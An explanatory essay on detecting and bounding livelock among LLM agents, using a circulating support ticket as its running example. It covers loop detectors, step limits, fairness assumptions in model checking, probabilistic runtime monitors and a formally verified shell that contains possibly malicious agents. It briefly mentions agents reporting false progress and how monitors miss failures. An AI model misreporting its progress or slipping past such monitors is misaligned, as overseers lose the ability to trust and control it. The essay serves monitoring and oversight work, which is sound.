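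Processes can detect a cycle without any single program seeing the whole graph. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (1983), by Chandy, Misra and Haas, describes a method in which a waiting process sends a short message, called a probe, to the process it is waiting for. If that process is also waiting, it passes the probe on; if it is active, it discards the probe. If the probe gets back to the process that first sent it, that process is on a cycle. When billing and security both have the ticket open and wait for each other, billing's probe returns in two steps.

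If an agent needs a reply from only one of several others, a cycle in the graph doesn't prove deadlock, because someone outside the cycle may reply. Chandy, Misra and Haas give a separate algorithm for that case. A cycle search also misses the fault that TraceFix found in its survey-paper protocol, because the chain of waiting ended at an analyst who had already finished. Finally, the graph shows only the waiting that somebody records, so if a language model just writes that it will continue once security replies, the graph may contain no arrow for that wait.

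The circulating ticket never produces a cycle in a wait-for graph, because at every moment one agent holds the ticket and can act, while the other has handed it over and isn't waiting for anything. The agents' rules do depend on each other, but the graph shows only who is waiting now.

### When the same state comes back

A monitor can prove that a livelock is happening if the system is deterministic and the monitor records its whole state. Let sᵢ be the state after i steps. In a deterministic system, each state has exactly one successor, so if sᵢ = sⱼ for some i < j, then

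sᵢ₊ₖ = sⱼ₊ₖ for every k ≥ 0.

The system must repeat the steps from i to j forever. For the circulating ticket, the monitor could raise the alarm after two handoffs. This doesn't contradict the three verdicts, because the monitor now has information about the agents that rules out every continuation in which the ticket closes.

If security may also escalate the ticket, a repeated state shows only that the loop can continue. The less likely security is to choose differently next time, the more worrying the repeated state is.

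The record can also be incomplete. On Wikipedia, a redirect's text returned to an earlier version only because someone had renamed the page it pointed to. The telephone provider help page *What are Call Loops and how can I avoid them?*, from 8x8, describes a loop that depends on a forwarding rule set on the desk phone itself, which 8x8's system cannot detect. A complete record of the ticket would have to include the customer, who might end the loop by withdrawing the dispute.

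If the agents share a growing conversation, the full state never repeats, so the monitor has to compare only the holder, the lock and the dispute. A match on these suggests a livelock but doesn't prove one.

Many detectors for language-model agents compare only actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests computing a hash, a short code, for each tool call and its arguments. A loop is detected at time t if

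hash(aᵢ) = hash(aⱼ) for some i < j ≤ t with j − i ≤ W,

where aᵢ is the i-th action and W is the size of the window. The ticket's two handoffs alternate, so a window of 1 misses the loop and a window of 2 catches it. A loop through five agents needs a window of at least 5. Whatever the window, the test fails if the model words its handoff note a little differently each time. It also raises an alarm when an agent checks twice on a long job, although the guide's more cautious version waits until the same call has appeared k times.

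### How well does detecting repetition work?

A detector can look for similar steps instead of identical ones. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested this on a stock-market application with a supervisor, a search agent and a stock agent. They ran 525 questions under each of three sets of instructions and labelled 57 of the 1,575 runs as containing a "bad cycle". In these runs, the agents either hit the framework's step limit or kept producing information they already had.

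| What the detector looked for | Bad cycles found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent calls between the same two steps | 44% | 5% |
| Unusually frequent sequences of steps | 88% | 30% |
| Very similar outputs | 91% | 16% |
| Frequent sequences, confirmed by similar outputs | 86% | 62% |

Frequent calls were a poor sign of trouble because healthy runs often contain them too. Similar outputs were also misleading, because the stock agent returned long lists of prices and the similarity measure rated the lists for two different companies as nearly identical.

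The combined method found 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. That may be good enough for choosing which runs a person should inspect, but if every alarm stopped a run, more than a third of those stops would interrupt a healthy one. George and colleagues report 98% accuracy, compared with the 96% that a detector would score by never raising an alarm, because bad cycles are rare. Their results use the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the method may do worse on a new application. They analysed complete runs and leave detection during a run to future work.

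### Has the task come any closer to done?

A monitor can check for improvement instead of repetition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating an agent as stuck if its state hasn't changed for k steps. This works for the ticket if "state" means the lock and the dispute, but not if it includes the holder, because the holder changes at every handoff.

Even a change in something important may not be progress. In the *CoAgent* example, two agents kept halving each other's numbers, so the values changed at every step and never settled. In the Kubernetes loop, the number of missing pods rose and fell as one controller evicted them and another replaced them.

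Comparing each value with the best one so far is safer. Suppose the number of unresolved problems goes 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. Every second round improves on the one before it, but the count never falls below 2. A monitor could require a new low at least once every k rounds. If the count starts at M and the task is done at 0, the task must then finish or trigger an alarm within k × M rounds. The circulating ticket starts with two obstacles, and neither ever goes away, so the alarm comes after k rounds.

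The choice of k matters because healthy work can go a long time without visible improvement. An agent may spend ten rounds looking for the cause of a bug while the number of failing tests stays the same.

A monitor should measure progress from the system's records, not from the agents' opinions. A billing agent could honestly report every handoff as progress, and agents often don't have to report anything. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examines the source code of five deployed systems that run agents for voice, home automation and coding. None requires agents to report progress in order to continue, although one has a separate detector that can mark a conversation as stuck.

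### How telephones and email stop loops

A detector for loops between two parties can miss a loop among three. Kantor (1996), in *Re: Is Concurrent Call Forwarding Possible?*, recalls a telephone exchange at the University of California, San Diego, that in 1986 could handle A and B forwarding to each other. But when A forwarded to B, B to C and C back to A, a call to A made the whole exchange stop responding. The fix was to forward each call only once, so a call to A would reach B but never go on to C, even when C's phone was free.

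A less drastic solution is to count how many times a call has been forwarded. Al Varney of AT&T Network Systems described the usual method for telephone calls in 1993. When one exchange passes a call to another, it includes the count in the signalling data. Each exchange adds its own forwardings, and if the total exceeds a limit, usually 10, the caller hears a tone. Varney told a person who had asked about loops that an exchange needs "just a count" rather than the call's entire path.

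The count works only if every network passes it on, and in 1993 some connections between networks didn't. Many exchanges also had a local rule that a number could forward only one unanswered call at a time. A looping call comes back to A while A's first forwarding is still unanswered, so A won't forward it again. The rule needs no information from other networks, but it sometimes blocks a legitimate call, such as a second call to be forwarded to voicemail before voicemail has answered the first. Similarly, an agent could remember which open tickets it has handed off and send a person any that come back unchanged.

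In SIP, a standard for internet calls (RFC 3261, 2002), each request has a Max-Forwards field that normally starts at 70. Every server that passes the request on subtracts one from the field, and a server that receives a request with the field at zero returns an error.

This limits how far a request can travel, but not how many copies can exist. A SIP server may send one request to several destinations at once. If two addresses each forward every request to both addresses, the number of copies doubles at every hop and could in theory reach 2⁷⁰. RFC 5393 (2008) therefore requires servers that send a request to several destinations to check for loops, and adds a limit on parallel copies. Agents that divide a task into subtasks could multiply work in the same way if every subtask inherited the full remaining allowance. Splitting the allowance among the subtasks would prevent this.

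Email relies partly on labels. In RFC 3834 (2004), Keith Moore recommends that automatic replies carry a field identifying them as automatic, and that other automatic responders not answer them. A responder also shouldn't send the same reply to the same person more than once in several days. Error messages have an empty return address, and mail servers must not answer them with further errors. That rule would stop the loop that Li and colleagues found, in which someone forwards mail to a user who doesn't exist.

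These labels work only if every program follows them. Banning replies to automatic messages would also be too strict for most agents, because many of their useful exchanges consist entirely of such messages.

### Limits that count the wrong thing

Most agent frameworks also have counters. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph stops a run after 25 steps by default, and AutoGen lets developers combine limits on messages and tokens with a check for particular text. Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI's library raises an error if a run exceeds a maximum number of turns.

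An agent's step limit may reset at every handoff, unlike a telephone forwarding count, which stays with the call. If every handoff starts a new run with a limit of 25 steps, and the billing and security agents each use one step per run, neither will reach the limit even after 1,000 handoffs. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this weakness with a shared allowance.

If the count were passed along with the ticket, the loop would end after 25 steps. If each agent kept its own count for that ticket, the loop would end after at most 50. Both methods fail if an agent closes the ticket and opens a new one for the same problem, or passes it to another company that gives it a new number.

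### What does a limit cost?

Any limit will stop some healthy tasks. Suppose a healthy task has probability p of finishing in each round, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it is still unfinished after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one half, a limit of 6 rounds wrongly stops 1 task in 64, or 1.6%, and a limit of 10 stops 1 in 1,024, or 0.1%. Slower tasks need much higher limits:

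| Chance of finishing in each round | Stopped by a limit of 6 | Stopped by a limit of 10 | Limit needed to stop at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1/5 | 26% | 11% | 31 |
| 1/10 | 53% | 35% | 66 |

If livelocks are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the tickets a monitor stops are healthy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tickets circulate forever and the rest have an even chance of closing in each round. A limit of six rounds stops all 100 circulating tickets and about 155 healthy ones, while a limit of ten stops only about 10 healthy ones. The higher limit adds 400 rounds on the circulating tickets and about 290 on the healthy ones, or just under five rounds for each of the 145 healthy tickets it spares. That seems well worth it unless rounds are very expensive or do harm.

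Real tasks won't all have the same chance of finishing. If half of them have a 50% chance of finishing each round and the other half have a 10% chance, a limit of 10 rounds stops about 17% of all tasks, nearly all from the slower group. Developers should set the limit from records of how long successful tasks take, preferably separately for each kind of task. Those records should be collected under a high limit, because a low one removes the slow successes from the data.

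A limit does less damage if somebody can resume the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a stopped agent report what it has done, explain why it couldn't finish, suggest a remedy and save its state. A useful report on the ticket would show that the account is both locked and disputed, and include each agent's reason for handing the ticket over.

### A detector with a proof

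Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, built a detector for systems whose agents share data, and proved properties of its code with Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust. It looks for four problems:

- Stale generation: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is still composing its output, and the first acts on the old value.
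- Phantom tool: an agent decides to use a tool that disappears before the agent calls it.
- Causal cascade: the system cancels one agent's work but keeps another agent's work that depended on it.
- Tool-effect reordering: an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them.

For three of these, Khan proved that the detector raises an alarm exactly when the trace fits the formal definition. For causal cascades, the detector checks a broader pattern, because ordinary logs often don't record which work depended on which. The broader pattern can cause false alarms, for example when an agent reads a starting value that nobody logged.

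Khan ran the detector on 700 synthetic traces, from four scenarios with planted problems and three without, and on 300 sessions with GPT-4o. It found stale generation in all 100 sessions of an editing task, 35 of 100 in a three-agent support task and 1 of 100 in a planning task. Khan designed these tasks to produce different rates, so the results don't show how common the problem is in practice. The detector found no stale generation in 600 traces from the collection that Cemri, Pan and colleagues had labelled, but few of these had the kind of shared data in which the problem can arise. Another 642 traces were in formats that Khan's software couldn't convert.

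An alarm can correctly flag stale information that made no difference to an agent's decision. In cases of stale generation, Khan gave the agents the up-to-date value and checked whether their decisions changed. Reviewers decided differently in all 43 cases and engineers in 18 of 33, but editors in none of 100, because they hadn't relied on the value.

In another test, Khan gave models a task whose steps had to happen in order, such as creating a database before sending live traffic to it. The test used LangGraph, which can run several tool calls at the same time. With simulated delays, the actions took effect in the wrong order in 24 of 33 batches. The transcript listed the results in the right order every time, so a monitor that read only the transcript would have missed all 24 failures.

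The detector does not check for livelock. Khan lists liveness among the gaps in the proofs and treats step repetition as a different kind of failure. Each of the four problems can appear in full in a finite trace, so a program can check for it exactly, but a ticket that never closes leaves no such pattern. Billing and security always act on current information, use tools that exist and take their steps in order. The detector would therefore find nothing wrong however many times they passed the ticket back and forth, as long as the log included the ticket's starting values.

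## What changes when an agent's behaviour is learned?

Each open ticket in the table of nine states had exactly one next state, because the billing and security agents followed written rules. Suppose the company now runs both agents on language models and gives them the same rules as instructions. The models will probably follow them most of the time, but nobody can read a model's next action from its billions of parameters, and a model may handle the same ticket differently at different times. Whoever writes the table for the model checker therefore has to decide what to enter in the next-state column.

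### Any answer, or always the same one

The usual choice is to list everything the language model could do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, gives the example of AgentVerify, which treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle (a component that may return any permitted answer) inside a finite-state machine. Xia and colleagues do much the same in TraceFix, whose checker explores every option, even one the real model would almost never choose.

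Treating the model as a component that may return any answer works well for safety properties. If no possible sequence of answers leads to a bad state, the real model's answers can't lead to one either. But this approach fails for liveness properties, because such a component may return an unhelpful answer every time. TraceFix avoids this problem because it doesn't check liveness.

Khan instead assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, one repeat of the full state would prove a livelock. Khan concedes that deployed models vary their outputs and aren't fully deterministic even when set to pick the most likely word each time. The assumption fits systems that record every answer and replay it after a crash. However, a replay shows only what an agent did on one visit to a state, and a livelock depends on what it does on all later visits.

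### The fairness dilemma

Suppose the checker lets each agent, on its turn, either hand the ticket over or finish the work and close the ticket. The results then depend entirely on whether the engineer assumes strong fairness, which means that a choice available again and again is eventually taken.

| Ticket | Written rules | Any choice, no fairness | Any choice, strong fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
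| Locked and disputed | loops forever | may loop forever | closes |
| All others | closes | may loop forever | closes |

The checker cannot separate the ticket that gets stuck from the others, with or without a fairness assumption. Without fairness, it reports every cycle that the models might continue. This includes a ticket on an account with no lock and no dispute, because two agents could pass it back and forth forever if they behaved unreasonably enough. With fairness, it treats every cycle with an exit as harmless, including the one that agents following their instructions would never leave.

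This dilemma predates language models. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems (A Research Agenda)* (van Glabbeek, 2017) describes it for a protocol that keeps sending a message over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives. If the channel may lose every message, no such protocol can be proved correct, and an engineer who stops there never looks for other mistakes in its logic. If the engineer assumes that some message eventually gets through, the proof succeeds, but its conclusion is false for any channel that loses every message.

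*Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) notes that nobody can prove a meaningful liveness property without some assumption of this general kind. It also quotes the view that ordinary implementations "tend not to be fair". A weaker assumption called justness is a possible compromise, and van Glabbeek explains it with two small programs:

- In the first, two independent processes run side by side. One sets x to 1, and the other keeps adding 1 to y.
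- In the second, a single process keeps choosing between setting x to 1 and adding 1 to y.

Most theories of concurrency treat these two programs as equivalent because the same steps are available at every point. But in the first program, nothing blocks the process that sets x, so x should eventually become 1. The second program might choose y every time and never set x. Under the assumption called justness, x must eventually become 1 in the first program, but not necessarily in the second. According to *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018), ordinary implementations almost always satisfy this assumption.

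An agent that decides on each turn whether to escalate a ticket is like the second program, so justness gives no reason to expect that it will ever escalate. A separate timer that emails a supervisor once a ticket is an hour old is like the first program. Because the agents can't interfere with the timer, we can reasonably assume in a proof that the email goes out.

Developers can also make the checker's results more useful by moving rules from the agents' instructions into the tools. Suppose the tool that settles disputes refuses locked accounts, the tool that unlocks accounts refuses disputed ones, and nobody can close a ticket while its account is locked or disputed. Because the tools block these steps whatever the agents attempt, developers can delete them from the checker's model. A ticket whose account is both locked and disputed can then never be closed, so the checker reports it even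 under strong fairness and clears all the other tickets. Both results are correct for the written rules, but clearing the other tickets still assumes that the agents eventually do something sensible.

### Giving each round a chance of success

Probability can distinguish a loop that usually ends quickly from one that could go on for weeks. If each round closes the ticket with the same probability p, the chance that it is still open after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the loop ends almost surely (with probability 1). It takes 1/p rounds on average, or five rounds if p is 0.2 and 100 if p is 0.01. Both loops end if we assume strong fairness, but the company would no doubt regard the slower one as a failure.

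Tickets also differ from one another. Suppose 95% of them have p = 0.2 and the other 5%, perhaps those with some awkward combination of problems, have p = 0.01. The share still open after 20 rounds is

0.95 × 0.8²⁰ + 0.05 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.011 + 0.041 = 5.2%.

The average of p over all tickets is 0.1905. If every ticket had that average p, only 0.8095²⁰, or about 1.5%, would remain open.

In practice, nobody knows p for each ticket, and an analyst would estimate it by counting closures in the logs. The average ticket takes 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75 rounds. About one round in 9.75 therefore ends in a closure, which gives an estimate of 0.103. This estimate is wrong too, though in a different way:

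| Rounds | Actually still open | Predicted from the average p | Predicted from the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 50 | 3.0% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.8% | less than 0.0001% | 0.002% |

The estimate from the logs gives the right average length, but it overestimates the share of tickets still open after 20 rounds and greatly underestimates the share still open after 100. No single value of p would fit, because slow tickets make up 5% of tickets at the start and 79% of those still open after 20 rounds. The chance that an open ticket closes in the next round falls from 19% to 5% over those 20 rounds, although no individual ticket has become harder.

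The analyst could fix this by estimating p separately for each kind of ticket. That requires knowing which features of a ticket matter, and the logs may not record them.

### Chances that shrink, match or move

The calculation also assumes that p stays constant for any one ticket, which is doubtful if the agents read a record that grows with every handoff. A history of 40 handoffs might lead a model to treat handing over as normal, or it might alert the model that something is wrong.

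If a ticket's chance of closing shrinks quickly enough from round to round, the ticket may never close. Van Glabbeek makes this point against people who defend fairness by arguing that anything with a positive probability must eventually happen. Suppose a ticket closes with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. Although the chance of closing is never zero, half of such tickets circulate forever. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, every ticket almost surely closes, but the average number of rounds is infinite.

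Copies of the same model can also prolong a conflict by making the same choices. Suppose two agents want the same file, and the conflict ends when exactly one of them backs off. If each independently backs off half the time, each round has a 1/2 chance of ending the conflict, which lasts two rounds on average. If the copies instead have a 90% chance of making identical choices in each round, and otherwise choose independently, the chance of success falls to 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% per round and the average rises to 20 rounds. If they always make identical choices, the conflict never ends. Testing one agent alone would not distinguish these three cases, because it would back off half the time in each.

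Some methods don't assume that failures are independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and these limits hold however the failures of its components are correlated. For example, if two detectors of personal data each miss 5% of cases, they both miss 0.25% if their errors are independent but could both miss as many as 5% if not, so the safe limit is 5%. This approach wouldn't help with the two agents above. When each backs off half the time, the probability that exactly one does so could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the correlation, so somebody has to run the agents together to measure it.

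Any measurement of p also applies only to one version of the system. In the dining-philosophers tests, one extra paragraph of instructions cut a model's deadlock rate from 90% to zero in 20 runs, so a small edit can have a large effect. A supplier may also update an agent's model while the company's own code stays the same.

### Learning the odds from traces

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes measuring an agent's behaviour continuously as it works. Developers manually define states, such as "trying to fix the bug", and actions, such as "search the code". AgentGuard records each step the agent takes and uses the counts to build a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent chooses a particular action in a particular state. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates quantities such as the maximum probability of success and the minimum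 expected number of cycles to completion.

Koohestani suggests that a very high expected number of cycles indicates a loop, and that the system could then stop the agent automatically. The method is attractive because it needs no access to the language model and adapts as the agent's behaviour changes, but it is still a proof of concept. Koohestani applied it to RepairAgent, a single agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools, but does not report how many loops the method detects or how many false alarms it raises. Koohestani leaves support for several interacting agents to future work.

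Calculating the expected number of cycles also runs into the fairness dilemma. The smallest expected number assumes that the agent picks the most helpful action in every state. Suppose security has escalated a circulating ticket once in a thousand turns. The calculation would still assume that it escalates straight away, so the expected number would be low and no alarm would follow. The largest expected number is no better, because it is infinite whenever the agent could keep choosing to continue.

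A Markov chain avoids this problem by replacing the agent's free choices with frequencies observed in practice. *ProbGuard*, first called Pro2Guard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), learns such a chain before deployment. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The method estimates from past traces how often each state leads to each other state. At runtime, a monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

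Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. They learned each chain from 30 traces.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent at the same threshold | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. A warning preserved much more of the work, which suggests that it might also help for a livelock monitor to warn agents before stopping them.

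The experiment measured safety, but the method could be adapted to livelock. ProbGuard can already handle rules of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within K steps" by adding a countdown to the state. With a countdown of ten handoffs, the same calculation would give the probability that a ticket closes within ten handoffs.

It would be a mistake to use such a chain to check whether the ticket *eventually* closes. Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible, so that a rare step missing from 30 traces doesn't count as impossible. Suppose the traces contain 1,000 handoffs of locked, disputed tickets by each agent, and no closures. If the experts think closure is possible, the method estimates its probability as 1 in 1,002 per turn. In the resulting chain, the ticket closes almost surely, after about 1,000 handoffs.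 The imaginary observation has the same effect as a fairness assumption. Adding a deadline gives a much more sensible result, about a 1% chance that the ticket closes within ten handoffs.

Thirty traces are also far too few for a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 traces for 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within ten percentage points of the truth. That guarantee would hold only if the chosen facts included everything relevant to the agent's next step. If they leave out the kind of ticket, the chain will have the same error as the analyst's calculation with a single p, and more traces won't correct it. The chains also stay fixed after deployment, so they can go out of date.

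### What do clean test runs establish?

A simpler approach is to run the whole system many times and count the failures. Suppose 1,000 independent runs all succeed. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n.

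This is useful and requires no model of the agents. But a company that handles 10,000 tickets a day could still have up to 30 stuck every day. To lower that limit to one a day, it would need about 30,000 clean runs.

The tester also has to decide when to give up on a run, so the test measures a bounded property, such as whether a ticket closes within 20 rounds. The runs have to be independent samples of the tickets the company will receive. Running each of 100 tickets ten times gives much less information about a new ticket than running 1,000 different tickets once each.

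Rare combinations can be missing from the sample. If one ticket in 500 is both locked and disputed, a random sample of 1,000 tickets has about a 14% chance of containing none. If the testers write the tickets themselves and don't think of this combination, they will never test it. The 0.3% bound would still be correct for the mix of tickets they used.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how much the mix can matter. They tested gates, which are programs that check an agent's work before the system accepts a step as done. They damaged finished work in 209 ways and the gates wrongly accepted none of it, which puts an upper bound of 1.8% on the error rate. But they had already used the same damage to find and fix faults in the gates. When they tried new kinds of damage on the unchanged gates, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3%. Developers who revise their agents' instructions until every test passes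 should expect a similar problem, and should reserve some tickets for testing that they don't use for the revisions.

Finally, the result applies to the version the testers ran. The old runs are still informative if a later change to the model or the instructions made little difference, but testers need new runs to find that out.

### Checking the network itself

In principle, a checker could work directly from the neural network that makes the decisions. A trained network is an exact mathematical function, so the checker would not have to guess what it might do. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) does this for small networks that have a memory and interact with an uncertain environment.

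One way to check a learned agent is to translate its network and environment into linear inequalities, with some extra variables that must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for a run that violates the requirement. For requirements with a fixed time limit, this always gives an answer eventually. There is a proof that no algorithm can do the same for every requirement without a time limit, such as "the goal is eventually reached".

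Their method can still settle some of these cases. To refute "eventually", it searches for a lasso, a run that enters a cycle and never reaches the goal. The environment and the network's memory must both return to exactly the same values, so that the run can repeat forever. The circulating ticket is an example. To confirm "eventually", the method can try to show that every run reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps.

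One experiment checked whether an agent swinging a pendulum would eventually get it upright. For a network with two recurrent layers of ten units each, three of the four checks had not finished after 10,000 seconds. The largest networks in the study had two layers of 32 units. Hosseini and colleagues also checked teams of two and four agents, but only for up to nine time steps, and the time needed grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

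These are real advances, and on one task the method was several times faster than the best earlier one. But a language model has billions of parameters, its memory is a long text, and its environment includes customers who can write anything. Koohestani considers exhaustive verification of modern language models computationally infeasible. The approach is more promising for small learned components, such as a network that only decides which agent receives a ticket.

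### A verified shell around unverified agents

Some guarantees don't depend on what the agents do, which is the best reply to all these difficulties. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the ordinary software around a language model. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify PocketFlow, a very small agent framework.

The proof treats the language model as a procedure with no body that can return any action from a fixed list of four types. The surrounding software rejects actions that break its policy, so the agent can read files only in its own workspace, call only approved tools, and take another step only while a step counter is below its limit. Dafny confirmed that these rules hold for every possible sequence of actions, so they hold even if the model is confused, malicious, or later updated.

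Letting the model choose any action made liveness impossible to prove, but the loop here must still end, because the counter rises at every step whichever action the model picks. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) has an equally short proof for an agent that keeps revising a draft on a critic's advice. The critic adds one to a counter each round, and the loop stops at a fixed maximum whatever the other signals are, even if an adversary writes the drafts. The paper originally also claimed that successive drafts get steadily closer together. It now offers a weaker version of that claim as a conjecture and proves only that the loop stops.

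The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does passes through the verified software and each call to the model returns, which in practice requires a timeout. The counter must also count the right thing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications, and found that a specification could pass every check while leaving a relevant field empty, which made the rule about that field true but meaningless. A limit on steps would be just as meaningless if handoffs between agents didn't count as steps.

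The loop may end in what Liu calls forced truncation, with the work unfinished. Moon and Varshney do not try to prove anything about the content of that work. A shell can refuse to mark a task as done until an independent check has passed, as the gates of Bhardwaj and colleagues do. Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that adding a language model as a second judge, and requiring both to approve, can never increase the number of bad results accepted. But it can increase the number of good results rejected. Each such rejection adds another round, so a stricter shell will reach its limit more often.

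For the billing and security agents, a shell could guarantee that every ticket either closes or reaches a person within ten handoffs. Developers could prove this safety property without knowing anything about the language models, provided that ordinary code counts the handoffs and sends the ticket to a person at the limit. The number of tickets that would close without reaching a person depends on the models, so the company would have to measure it.
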